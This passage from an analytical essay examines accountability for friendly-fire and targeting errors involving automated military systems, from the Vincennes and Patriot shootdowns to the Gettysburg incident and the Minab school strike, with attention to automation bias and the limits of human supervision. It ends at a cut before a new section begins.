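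Crowe thought the correct altitude probably would not have changed the decision, since an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked. He added that the crew would still have treated the contact as presumed hostile even without the F-14 label. Fogarty was less certain, concluding that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's computer data. His conclusion counts against blaming the sensors, because the radar data were correct and the errors came from the people reporting them.

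Nobody aboard received lasting discipline. Fogarty found no negligence or culpable conduct. Crist issued the adviser a non-punitive letter of censure for failing to ensure that what he told the captain was accurate. Crowe recommended withdrawing the letter, partly because publicity had made a private, educational letter impossible, and Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci agreed. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that Carlucci promised changes to the ships' displays. Rogers received the Legion of Merit, a military decoration, at the end of his tour.

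In Bovens's sense, the officers gave an account, because their superiors questioned them, judged them and could have punished them. But the forum was not very independent. Fogarty belonged to Crist's staff, and the admiral who had approved the engagement also served under Crist. According to Cox, the public version of the investigation omitted that Vincennes had entered Iranian waters in pursuit of the gunboats, against standing orders. That omission directed attention to the last few minutes and away from the captain's earlier choice, which he had more time to consider.

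### Accountability for a shared picture

No one on Vincennes could testify to having seen a hostile F-14 descending toward the ship. One sailor had seen a military code, another had typed a label, and others had called out altitudes. Each could explain his own part, and Rogers could explain why he trusted them, but the complete picture came only from combining their information. Crowe argued that this is normal, since a watch team works as a unit and nobody can double-check every piece of data in battle.

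Recordings can partly make up for the lack of an eyewitness. Before Fogarty's team finished analyzing the tapes, Crowe told the public that the aircraft was diving and outside its air corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that the investigation contradicted both statements. Without the tapes, investigators would have had the accounts of several sailors who sincerely remembered a descent. One said of the figure 7,800 feet, "That, I haven't been able to get out of my mind." But the tapes had a serious gap. Investigators could not extract data from the display system, so they could not determine what Rogers, his adviser and the tactical action officer (TAO) had done at their own consoles.

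Some of the failures occurred between organizations. Cmdr. David Carlson, the captain of Sides, judged the contact to be an airliner. According to Cox, Carlson did not tell Vincennes because he assumed its more advanced radar gave it a better picture. Forceful backup depends on people believing they may know something the decision-maker does not, and a reputation for superior sensors can discourage that belief. Two of Carlson's crew also remembered identifying an airliner and telling their TAO, who did not recall it.

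Rogers's headquarters told him to warn the aircraft first and then agreed to the engagement, but it had no time to verify the identification. Its agreement could confirm that the rules allowed him to fire on a hostile F-14, but it added no evidence that the aircraft was one, because headquarters was relying on what Vincennes had told it. An inquiry that treats such an approval as a second check on the identification counts the same information twice, as the fusion software did.

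On a shared display, users often cannot see how old data is or where it came from. On the Vincennes, the large screen could not show altitude in real time, and the label read "F-14". A label reading "one IFF reply, four minutes ago, not repeated" would have given Rogers a reason to question it. But if every item carried such details, an overloaded crew might read none of them. In preliminary tests of missile-planning displays by Cummings and colleagues, military users found that a detailed version created too much work, while a simpler graphical one left out details they needed to understand the problem. A reasonable compromise is to show the age and source of only the few facts that would change a decision to fire.

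Hew, an Australian defense researcher, argues that a commander who moves symbols around a screen by rote cannot be a moral agent, a person whom others can properly praise or blame for the action. He compares the commander to the man in the philosopher John Searle's "Chinese Room" thought experiment. The man doesn't understand Chinese, but he answers cards of Chinese symbols by looking up the correct replies in an English rulebook, so people outside the room might think he knows the language.

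Hew sets two conditions for avoiding this. The commander must think about what the symbols mean, and must be able to find out whether they are true. The first condition was not met in the confusion over track 4474. Rogers probably meant "the aircraft coming toward us", but at least one crew member apparently typed the four digits and read out whatever came back.

Hew would accept evidence that the equipment works, together with earlier trials under similar conditions, as meeting the second condition, so a captain would not have to inspect the radar itself during an attack. He also holds people accountable if they could have checked the symbols and chose not to. By that standard, Vincennes is an imperfect example, because the correct altitude was available on a console. The argument fits better when a crew receives another ship's track over a data link and cannot examine the measurements behind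 it.

Hew acknowledges that, even then, it is difficult to establish that a commander was acting by rote. He also knows of no accepted procedure for dividing responsibility among the people who designed, approved and built a system that prevented its user from checking the truth. His argument gives a reason to excuse the commander but does not show who should be held responsible instead.

### The F-15E losses over Kuwait

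Direct observation can also fail, and an incident over Kuwait may be an example. On March 2, 2026, during the war with Iran, Kuwaiti air defenses mistakenly shot down three US F-15E fighters, according to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). All six crew members ejected and survived. The announcement did not specify whether the missiles came from the ground or from another aircraft.

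A Kuwaiti pilot soon came under suspicion. Rogoway (2026), in *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles*, cited a Wall Street Journal report that one F/A-18 had fired three missiles. The Journal's sources were three people familiar with initial reports, and Rogoway could not independently confirm their account. Unnamed sources had also told Air & Space Forces Magazine that they suspected at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 (*Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*).

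A former US fighter pilot told the magazine that a pilot who meets an unknown aircraft beyond visual range should first send an IFF query and, if no friendly reply comes, move in and identify the aircraft by eye. The former pilot called the incident "perplexing", because allied pilots train to follow procedures that prevent such mistakes and an F-15E is hard to mistake for an Iranian aircraft. All six crew members survived, which suggested that small heat-seeking missiles had hit the F-15Es from behind. The Kuwaiti pilot may have been close enough to see the aircraft, and at around 7 a.m. there may have been enough light.

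Nobody has publicly established that the pilot looked at the jets. A source quoted in The Daily Beast's *Trump Humiliated by Allied Pilot* (2026) said that Kuwaiti radar detected them flying toward Kuwaiti forces, who were already on edge and fired. An Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers in Kuwait the day before. If the pilot relied on someone else's radar track, the incident is more like the Vincennes case than a visual misidentification. People on the ground apparently made a similar mistake at much closer range when they took one of the ejected airmen for an Iranian.

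A pilot who fires after looking at an aircraft is easier to hold to account than a network, even if the pilot is wrong, because investigators can ask one person what he or she saw and why it looked hostile. They may get a more accurate answer from a network, but only if its operators kept the sensor data and a record of what users saw on their screens, as well as the final track.

The Kuwait inquiry had not settled the matter as of September 24, 2026. On that date, the Brazilian report *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) found that public information still did not fully explain the misidentification. The two facts that would most help explain it are whether the F-15Es' IFF was on, which was unclear in March, and whether the pilot identified them by eye or relied on someone else's track.

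## Can a human supervisor exercise real judgment in the time left?

In supervisory control, a machine does the task while a person watches and steps in if something goes wrong. Armed forces depend on this arrangement when they promise to keep a human in or on the loop. The promise has value only if that person can recognize a problem and step in within the minutes or seconds available.

### Why watching is harder than doing

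*The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) applies the engineer Thomas Sheridan's ten-level scale of automation to air defense. At level one a person does everything, and at level ten the computer acts and ignores the person. The most important change for accountability comes between level five, where the operator is "in the loop" and must approve an action, and level six, where the operator is "on the loop" and has a limited time to veto it. If the operator is distracted or asleep, the action is blocked at level five but goes ahead at level six. The absence of a veto therefore does not by itself show whether the operator judged the action to be right or never looked at it.

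Supervisors must also stay alert for an event that rarely happens. Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years of experience in Army air defense, writes in *Patriot Wars* that sustained attention is hard, stressful mental work and that it is unrealistic to expect it from people who monitor automation. Maj. Gen. Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defense center, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic."

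Good operators stop checking reliable software because their own experience gives them little reason to continue. If the software makes one error in 1,000 recommendations and an operator sees 50 per watch, an error comes up about once every 20 watches, and checking finds nothing on the other 19. As the software improves, errors become rarer and operators see even less reason to check.

Supervisors also lose situation awareness, which means noticing what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. Someone who tracks an aircraft by hand builds this understanding along the way, but a supervisor who has only watched must build it after the alarm sounds, when there is least time. Skills fade too, because the machine does the routine work on which people used to practice and leaves them the unusual cases. Simulators help, but instructors struggle to reproduce the extreme situations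 in which a person most needs to intervene. Automated cars raise the same problem, as a fatal crash involving an Uber test driver showed in 2018.

When time is short, people are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence. High pressure and stress strengthen this bias, according to research cited in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*.

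### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

In Patriot's semi-automatic mode, the operator is in the loop and must approve each launch. In automatic mode, the operator is on the loop, and the system fires unless the operator stops it. A contractor's engineer told Hawley that the automatic logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s American system built to destroy nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, among friendly aircraft. The Army at first told crews not to use automatic mode, but came to rely on it after Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991.

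On the night of March 22, 2003, a US Patriot missile destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado descending toward its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Patriot battery's software had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions, so the battery's crew believed it was attacking them.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the British inquiry, which found many contributing failures. The classification criteria covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide instead of the known Iraqi threat, and the Tornado's descent matched them. The jet's IFF equipment had a fault, probably in its power supply, that its crew did not know about. Nobody had loaded the battery with a second, unencrypted IFF code that all coalition aircraft carried, though a power failure might have prevented the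 jet from replying to that code as well. Some of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The battery's crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighboring battery and lacked a wider picture of the airspace.

Accounts differ on how much time the crew had. The British inquiry put it at about one minute. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives less than ten seconds for the decision, and ARI gives a similar figure for the whole interval from detection to impact. The Cove, an Australian Army website, reports that three minutes passed between the classification and the Tornado's destruction. These sources may have measured different intervals, but ARI's account still contradicts the inquiry's. The inquiry deserves the most weight because its members had the jet's data recorder and statements from British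 and American witnesses.

With a minute to decide, the crew could have waited briefly. The inquiry found that if they had, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained Patriot crews "to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system," so even before the war began, they were prepared to use less of the time available. The training had a purpose, because a crew that waited while a real anti-radiation missile approached could have died. US Central Command concluded that the crew had followed the rules of engagement and found no negligence, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

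Commanders then tried to give themselves a chance to review each launch by keeping the system in automatic mode but putting the launchers on standby, so that it could not fire. Later in the campaign, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. There was no missile to intercept, and the interceptor homed in on a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, Nathan White.

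The safeguard had put a human decision back into the sequence, and the tactical director made that decision without realizing it. Hawley reports that the director either did not know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. An Army board recommended a reprimand because he had not stopped the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this was hindsight bias, since the crews had done what the Army had taught them. The case resembles what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", in which an operator takes the blame for a system he or she barely controlled. But this defense is incomplete, because a director who orders launchers to ready should know what will happen next, even if the people who designed the procedure made the mistake easy.

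The pilot's father, a former combat pilot, said he did not hold the young men responsible, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. The military took more than 20 months to release its findings.

### What the 18 percent means

US Patriot units carried out 11 engagements in that war. Nine were against Iraqi ballistic missiles and two destroyed friendly aircraft, so 18 percent were mistakes. With so few cases, the underlying rate is very uncertain, and a 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 2 to 52 percent.

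The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, compared the engagements with friendly air traffic. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each enemy missile, and Patriot shot down about one in 20,500 of those flights. A pilot might find that risk acceptable in a war, but an operator about to approve a launch needs the 18 percent figure, which is an estimate of the chance that the target is friendly.

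The two figures are compatible because there were so many friendly flights. Software that mistook one sortie in 4,500 for a missile would have produced about as many false targets as real ones. The board noted that a largely automatic system suited a heavy missile attack but was a poor fit for these conditions, and it recommended giving operators more control.

Hawley thought more control would not have been enough, because Patriot in the hands of an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system." The operator has the authority to intervene but doesn't know enough to tell when, so the outcome is the same as if no one were supervising.

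At a briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army admitted that 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had weakened officers' skills in following other air traffic. Earlier tests had shown that the software misclassified tracks, but Hawley found that the crews' training never included this information. The Army also tended to put inexperienced soldiers in key positions. Its board of inquiry criticized training by "rote drills" and called the system too lethal for crews trained to such a limited standard.

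Hawley had warned the Army about these problems in 1992, so he had a reason to see the shootdowns as proof that he was right. But the British inquiry, the Army board and the Defense Science Board all criticized the training or the crews' trust in the software. Their agreement gives his view some support, though the British and American investigators shared evidence and so were not fully independent.

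Better training may not solve the problem. In a 2006 test of upgraded software, crews still often shot down simulated friendly aircraft or came close, although Hawley's team judged the crews' preparation inadequate. The Army later taught operators to question the system's classifications. In 2017, Hawley still considered the training too short, and he was no longer sure what training would be adequate for this job.

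### Experiments on accepting a machine's advice

The Army had taught Patriot crews to trust their system, so the shootdowns are weak evidence of how people treat a machine's advice without that training. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) studied how a representative sample of 9,000 adults in nine countries identified objects with help from a person or an AI. Participants with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little were more prone to automation bias, and the effect leveled off among the most knowledgeable. Responses also depended on the difficulty of the task, general trust in AI, and whether the adviser was described as highly competent.

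This pattern suggests that a short introductory course could make an officer more likely to defer to software. But the experiment cannot show what a course would do, because it compared people who already differed in knowledge and did not train anyone. Its participants were also civilians. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) studies a more relevant group by comparing cadets at the United States Military Academy with the general public, but cadets have not spent years at a console as experienced operators have.

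*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), by Colin Holbrook and colleagues, reports two experiments that simulated decisions to kill, with 558 participants in total. Participants classified briefly shown targets as enemies or civilians, heard a robot's opinion, and could change their classification before deciding whether to strike. The robot disagreed at random, yet participants reversed their classification in most of the cases where it did.

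People who do better than chance become less accurate when they defer to random advice. A person who is right 70 percent of the time but gives way in 60 percent of disagreements will be right in only 46 percent of those disagreements, which is worse than tossing a coin. The participants had no military training and no real lives at stake, so soldiers might defer less often. But soldiers usually have good reason to think their equipment works, which could make them defer more often.

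Limiting a supervisor's choices has a different effect. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten short videos. In each video the drone ran into trouble, and ten seconds later six possible actions appeared. An AI let one group choose from all six and the other groups from only four, two or one. Participants had up to seven seconds to choose an action or reject them all. In the last video every action led to a crash, and afterward participants rated how responsible they felt.

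Participants who could select only one action felt less responsible than everyone else, and ratings did not differ significantly among those with two, four or six options. Faas and colleagues report test statistics but not effect sizes. Dividing the Kruskal–Wallis statistic, 98.87, by one less than the number of participants gives 0.36, a large effect, which means the number of options accounts for about 36 percent of the variation in the ranked responsibility ratings. The same calculation gives 21 percent for how far participants felt they had caused the crash and 7 percent for how well they thought they understood the situation.

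Participants did not transfer the missing responsibility to the developer, whose responsibility they rated about the same. Their ratings of the AI's responsibility differed only slightly between the groups with one and six options. A designer who gives a supervisor only one option may therefore leave nobody who feels answerable for the result. However, these ratings reflect feelings, and a court or inquiry need not agree with them.

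The group with one option also made the most accurate decisions, because in the first nine videos the AI always left the correct action available and people only had to press the one active button. Good outcomes therefore cannot show that a supervisor exercised judgment. People in every group could reject all the actions, but they did so in fewer than 2 percent of decisions, probably because doing nothing could not save the drone.

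Everyone had the same seven seconds, so the experiment does not show how much more time would have helped.

### The 20-second reviews in Gaza

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call that officers had spent 20 seconds reviewing targets in Gaza, mainly to confirm that they were male. The targets came from Lavender, an Israeli system said to mark people as suspected members of armed groups. Abraham relied on six unnamed intelligence officers, one of whom said he had spent that long on each target early in the war and had been little more than a stamp of approval.

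The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists or to predict whether someone is a terrorist. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts must examine each target independently to check that it meets the legal requirements.

Outsiders cannot verify either version. Six officers are better evidence than one, but they may have worked in the same few units, and the military has an obvious interest in denying the story. Both accounts could also be partly true, since the rules may have required an independent examination that some officers did not carry out. The system's logs could show how long each review took and which files the officer opened.

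If the officer's account is accurate, lack of time was only part of the problem. Checking that a person is male cannot distinguish a fighter from a male civilian whom the software has confused with him, even if the reviewer spends ten minutes on the check.

### When a supervisor improves the result

Hawley does not oppose automated air defense, and he accepts that too much human intervention can also be dangerous. In a mass missile attack, operators who distrust the system and check every launch could be overwhelmed. He points to air traffic control, nuclear submarines and aircraft carrier decks, where organizations keep people alert to rare failures for years. So skilled supervision is possible, though Army Patriot units had not achieved it.

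Whether a supervisor helps depends on how well he or she can tell the machine's mistakes from its correct recommendations. If software is wrong in a proportion *p* of cases, and the supervisor stops a proportion *h* of the wrong recommendations and *f* of the right ones, supervision removes *hp* errors and adds *f*(1 − *p*). It reduces the total only if

*h* / *f* > (1 − *p*) / *p*

A good supervisor might stop 80 percent of wrong recommendations and 5 percent of right ones, making a wrong recommendation 16 times as likely to be stopped as a right one. The table uses these invented figures to show how many errors would remain in 1,000 cases.

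| Software's error rate | Ratio a supervisor needs | Errors without supervisor | Errors with supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 200 | 80 |
| 10% | 9 | 100 | 65 |
| 2% | 49 | 20 | 53 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 1 | 50 |

As the software improves, the same supervisor goes from reducing the total number of errors to increasing it. This is a serious argument for leaving reliable machines alone, but it depends on treating every error as equally bad. If striking the wrong target is ten times as bad as rejecting a valid one, the supervisor still helps when the software's error rate is 2 percent. The harm falls from 200 units to 89, with four wrong strikes and 49 valid targets rejected. In missile defense, wrongly stopping a launch can lead to as many deaths as wrongly allowing one. An officer who wrongly removes a building from a list of bombing targets can usually reconsider it the next day. Human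 review is therefore easier to justify for planned strikes than for missile defense.

Selective alerts can also help. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and that a warning system flags 100 cases containing 15 of the mistakes. The supervisor can spend ten times as long on each flagged case and needs a ratio of only about 6 instead of 49. With the same skill as before, the supervisor would stop 12 of the 15 mistakes and about four of the 85 correct recommendations. Total errors would fall from 20 to about 12. However, the other five mistakes would go through without review, and questions about them should go to whoever set the alert threshold.

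### When an approval is evidence of judgment

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue that supervisors can intervene only if they understand that action is needed and have the control to carry it out. Poorly designed oversight makes people responsible for harm they have no power to prevent. The tactical director in the F/A-18 case had the power to stop the engagement but did not understand what his order would do. Faas's participants who were given one option could describe the drone's problem, but could only accept the AI's answer or let the drone crash.

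An approval also adds little if the supervisor looked only at what the software had already used. Someone who reads the software's summary and agrees with it has repeated its conclusion, much as the allied ship in the earlier example repeated another ship's report. To test a recommendation, the supervisor needs information that could show it to be wrong, such as fresh video of a building or a call to another radar crew. There must be enough time for those checks. If they take 45 seconds, a supervisor who approves in 20 has skipped at least one, unless they did some of the work beforehand.

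A supervisor's past refusals also help show whether they are exercising real judgment. If an officer approved all of the last 500 recommendations, the software may have been right every time, or the officer may not have been checking. Test cases with known mistakes can help tell which. An officer who normally catches half of such mistakes has less than one chance in 1,000 of missing ten in a row, so one who approves all ten is almost certainly catching fewer than half.

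When an approval fails these tests, the click still shows that someone with authority was present and allowed the action. An inquiry would learn more from the people who chose the mode, designed the training and decided how many cases each officer had to handle. A fast approval can also follow careful work. An officer who studied a target for an hour in the morning may need only five seconds to approve the strike when the target appears in the afternoon. The click log records only those five seconds, so the inquiry also needs a record of the earlier study.

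## Who answered for the Gettysburg shootdown and the Minab school strike?

On December 22, 2024, the US Navy cruiser Gettysburg shot down an American fighter over the Red Sea. Both people aboard ejected safely, and within a year the Navy published an investigation that faulted the ship's captain. On February 28, 2026, two US Tomahawk cruise missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Nine months later, the United States had still not publicly accepted responsibility or officially named the person who approved the target.

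### The minutes before and after the launch

The strike group led by the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman had entered the Red Sea about a week earlier to fight the Houthis, an Iran-backed armed group in Yemen. The cruiser Gettysburg was in charge of the group's air defense, but it had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group and took no part in planning that day's strikes on Yemen, according to *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, an account of the investigation by the defense news site TWZ.

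Seck reports that the strike aircraft took off around 5 p.m. and that the Link 16 data link failed from about 6 p.m. until just after 9 p.m. The Houthis fired back sooner than the Navy expected, so commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the ships. Capt. Justin Hodges, who commanded the Gettysburg, told investigators this surprised him, and he called his superiors to voice concern. As the jets came back to the carrier, people on the cruiser believed all friendly aircraft had already landed. Two F/A-18s still in the air were labeled "unknown", and the crew mistook them for Houthi cruise missiles.

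The ship fired at the first jet at 11:25 p.m. and at the second about a minute later. The first jet's crew saw the missile climb and assumed it was chasing a drone. Then it turned toward them, and they ejected. The second crew used their afterburners to outrun the other missile, which passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them. The Gettysburg also targeted a third jet but did not fire.

The published times differ slightly. Seck's appear to be in GMT, which would put the first launch at 2:25 a.m. in Yemen, while TWZ places it shortly before 2 a.m. local time. Fabey's *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down of F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes US Central Command's statement from that day, which mentions only the "early morning hours". The ship may have kept a different time zone from Yemen's. The difference does not affect the order of events.

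The strike group had evidence of the mistake almost at once. At 11:25 its military lawyer noticed "blue", or friendly, tracks where the crew had reported a cruise missile, and someone on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." For almost five minutes, the battle watch captain, apparently the officer supervising the strike group's watch, gave no order to cease fire, hold fire or break off the engagement. TWZ adds that people ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. Both accounts can be true if those calls came from people without the authority to give the order, such as the pilots.

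An immediate order probably could not have saved the first jet, and it would have had only seconds to help the second. The delay was more dangerous for the third jet and for anyone else still in the air. The lawyer's observation also shows that the correct identification was on at least one screen at about the time of the first launch. The airliner's correct altitude was also on at least one screen on the Vincennes in 1988, and in both cases the information did not reach the captain in time.

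### Faults the watch team did not know about

Several sensors that could have corrected the mistake were not working properly. The Gettysburg had reduced its main radar's coverage while a helicopter landed on board, and restored it only shortly before the launches. An E-2D Hawkeye radar aircraft overhead was having trouble with its radar. The returning jets may therefore have looked like new contacts, with no history to show that they had come from a friendly strike.

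The IFF equipment had failed repeatedly during the deployment. Consoles sometimes displayed old replies, omitted encrypted military replies, or failed to match a reply to a track from another ship. In the last case, a friendly aircraft could answer correctly and still appear on the screen as unidentified. Several watchstanders told investigators that such problems were frequent, but the people on duty during the shootdown did not know that the IFF was not working. The Navy's handover rules require each watch to tell the next about broken equipment. Either nobody had recognized the fault before the handover, somebody failed to pass it on, or it began during the watch.

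A crew that does not know about such a fault will overestimate the chance that a contact with no displayed reply is a missile. Suppose, using invented figures, that one in ten contacts like these is a missile and that missiles never answer an IFF query. If the equipment displays 98 percent of friendly replies, a missing reply is 50 times as likely from a missile as from a friendly aircraft, and the chance that the contact is a missile rises from 10 percent to about 85 percent. If faulty equipment displays only half of the friendly replies, a missing reply is twice as likely from a missile, and the chance rises to only 18 percent. An operator who believes the faulty equipment works will still act on the 85 percent figure.

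Few people could have worked this out in the last minute before a launch, but the Navy had much longer to deal with the equipment. Business Insider, which reviewed the investigation, reports that early in the deployment the Navy had identified "significant degradation" in the system that connects the Gettysburg with other units. According to Seck, the strike group left the IFF failures essentially unaddressed. Investigators also noted that tiredness may have affected the crew.

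Training together might have exposed these weaknesses, but investigators found that the Gettysburg and the Truman had spent nearly 60 percent of their time at sea apart. A strike group official told them that the ships' joint exercise had lasted only two days, so the staff had to check off each item and move on, even when it had not worked.

### The finding against the captain

Investigators found the captain's decision to fire "neither responsible nor prudent", according to the report as quoted by TWZ, and wrong given all the information available to him. Business Insider quotes the same sentence with "decisions" instead of "decision", so it is unclear whether the investigators judged the two launches separately. They also found that he had lost awareness of the situation, that his team could not help him regain it, and that earlier choices, only some of them his own, had limited his options.

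Investigators based the finding partly on their view that the captain could have understood and reduced both the equipment faults and his crew's lack of skill. Hew's standard for commanders who could have checked their information leads to a similar result. Hodges also knew that commanders had reassigned strike jets to defend the ships, so he had reason to expect friendly aircraft nearby.

His best defense is that other ships had the IFF problem too. A Navy officer told reporters that it existed "across the board" and that the Navy had found several risky faults in the Aegis combat system's software. Between the shootdown and December 2025, the Navy spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis faults.

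This defense has limits. A captain cannot be expected to find a software fault that the Navy's engineers had missed, but he did not need to know the cause to learn that his IFF kept failing. More than 30 US warships took part in these operations, and Business Insider describes the Gettysburg case as the most serious friendly-fire incident of the Red Sea fighting. Other crews evidently coped with the fault or were luckier, since few of them may have had a carrier's jets landing nearby just after a missile attack.

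The finding against the captain is therefore reasonable, but the Navy's public explanation is incomplete. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the shootdown to too little joint training, a lack of forceful backup on the cruiser and a lack of cohesion across the strike group. It does not mention IFF, Link 16 or Aegis, so anyone who reads only this summary would conclude that people made all the mistakes. Navy officials praised the contractors for correcting the software quickly, but TWZ reports no finding about who had accepted the faulty software as fit for use.

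Vice Adm. George Wikoff, who signed off on the investigation, accepted part of the blame, writing that as fleet commander he had "failed to effectively assess the total risk" in the strike group. Such an admission is rare, but it also means that a reviewer of the findings had contributed to the problem. The investigation was further removed from the events than Fogarty's inquiry into the Vincennes, because Rear Adm. Kavon Hakimzadeh, who oversaw it, commanded a different strike group.

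Another officer replaced Hodges a little more than a month after the shootdown. Both Seck and TWZ write that the Navy "relieved" him, but the Navy also uses that word for a routine change of command. Fleet Forces Command's summary says the Navy removed the Truman's captain after a collision because of a loss of confidence, but it gives no information about Hodges. He probably lost his command because of the shootdown, but none of these accounts gives an official reason.

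The Navy also redacted the names of the people involved and any punishments. A senior officer told reporters that the Navy had taken "accountability actions" against the operators involved, but said, "I don't feel an obligation to publish those results to the world." Undisclosed punishments may still count as accountability in Bovens's sense, but outsiders cannot judge whether they were fair or whether anyone above the ship in the chain of command was punished. Investigators found that accounts from the air wing's crews had reached social media because the crews thought nobody was being held accountable.

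### How a school became a target

The Minab school stood on land that had been part of a compound of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces. The most detailed account of the strike is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, which relies mainly on unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation. It appears to be the Bloomberg News investigation that many later reports cite, so those reports add little independent support.

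Bloomberg counts at least 123 children among those killed in the school strike, while the prosecutor in Minab counted 156 dead, including 120 pupils. *623 trẻ em thiệt mạng tại Iran trong các đợt tấn công*, a Vietnamese report from Báo Gia Lai, says United Nations investigators cited the prosecutor's figures. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) also lists 26 teachers, seven parents, a school bus driver, a technician from a nearby clinic and a teacher's unborn child among the dead.

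The American record of the site was years out of date. Commercial satellite images show that by about 2017, the school had its own entrances and walls separating it from the base. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings on the ground. Officials said an intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main database used for targeting.

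In late February 2026, the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming air assault, which the officials said left less time to finalize targets. Staff entered the site into Maven with its old classification as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and it became one of the recommended targets for the first day. It is unclear from that description whether the software ranked the site highly or officers chose it themselves. In past conflicts, staff had taken hours to prepare lists of proposed targets, but with Maven they completed much of that work in several minutes.

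Lack of time explains only part of the error. The school had been visible from space for about nine years, and the analyst's warning was about seven years old. Because the record in the main database was wrong, another hour would have helped a reviewer only if they had used it to look at a recent image or search the other system. The rush made such a check less likely, but the armed forces could have corrected the record at any time since 2019 without delaying a strike.

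An accuracy rate also gives an empty warehouse the same weight as a school full of children. If the school had been the only error among 1,000 targets, 99.9 percent of the targets would have been correct, a rate that few systems achieve in tests. The school may not have been the only error, because the UN investigators also judged another US attack on the same day to be a probable war crime.

The table shows how far anyone has confirmed the main claims about the strike.

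| Claim | Who made it | Other public support |
|---|---|---|
| The school was separate from the base by 2017 | Unnamed officials | Commercial satellite images |
| An analyst recorded changes in 2019 | Unnamed officials | None known |
| Maven cut hours of target preparation to minutes | Unnamed people in the review | General claims about Maven's speed |
| Staff expected Maven to flag old data | Unnamed officials | None known |
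| No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the site | Unnamed officials | None known |
| The government was responsible for the data | A Palantir spokesperson | Two unnamed people familiar with the contracts |

The officials took part in the investigation, so they were in a position to know its results, but they may have had reasons to emphasize some causes over others. For example, career staff who opposed the cuts to civilian protection might give those cuts more weight than the full report does.

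### Maven and Palantir's position

The officials said some staff at US Central Command expected Maven to warn them if the intelligence on a target was old or inconsistent. It is not clear why they expected this. A Palantir spokesperson told the Los Angeles Times that the company was not responsible for the data or for detecting flaws in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

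If both accounts are accurate, nobody was checking the age of the data, because the staff thought the software did it and the company thought the government did. The software could then have worked as Palantir designed it and still have contributed to the strike, because people who thought it checked the data automatically had less reason to check the data themselves.

Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts agreed with the company that the government is mainly responsible for data quality. They added that users of such tools often come to rely on them in ways the contract does not cover. Palantir may have been in a good position to notice this, because it employs several former senior military officials, some of whom hold high-level clearances and keep the software running at Central Command's headquarters. An inquiry could examine whether those employees or the training materials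 encouraged the staff's belief, or whether anyone knew about the misunderstanding and did not correct it.

After the strike, Palantir added a function that rechecks the underlying intelligence and flags inconsistencies that people may have missed. A person familiar with the work said it had already caught some anomalies. If so, such a check was technically possible, and the Pentagon could have asked for one before the war. But adding it afterward does not prove that Palantir was negligent before the strike, especially if the Pentagon had never asked for it.

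The officials blamed an overreliance on AI, which is a mistake by people. In their account, people left the old classification in place, kept the analyst's note in a separate system, set the pace, and trusted the software to do something its maker says it was never meant to do. None of this requires an error by an AI model. Maven made it possible to move a wrong record through the early stages of targeting in minutes, with fewer occasions for someone to question it.

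On this evidence, the officials who put Maven at the center of targeting bear the main responsibility for the missing check. They could have read the contract, tested the software with an outdated record and told users what it did not check. An individual officer under pressure to finish a target list had much less chance to do this. Palantir's share of the responsibility depends on what its staff knew about how people were using the system.

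### The cuts to civilian-harm staff

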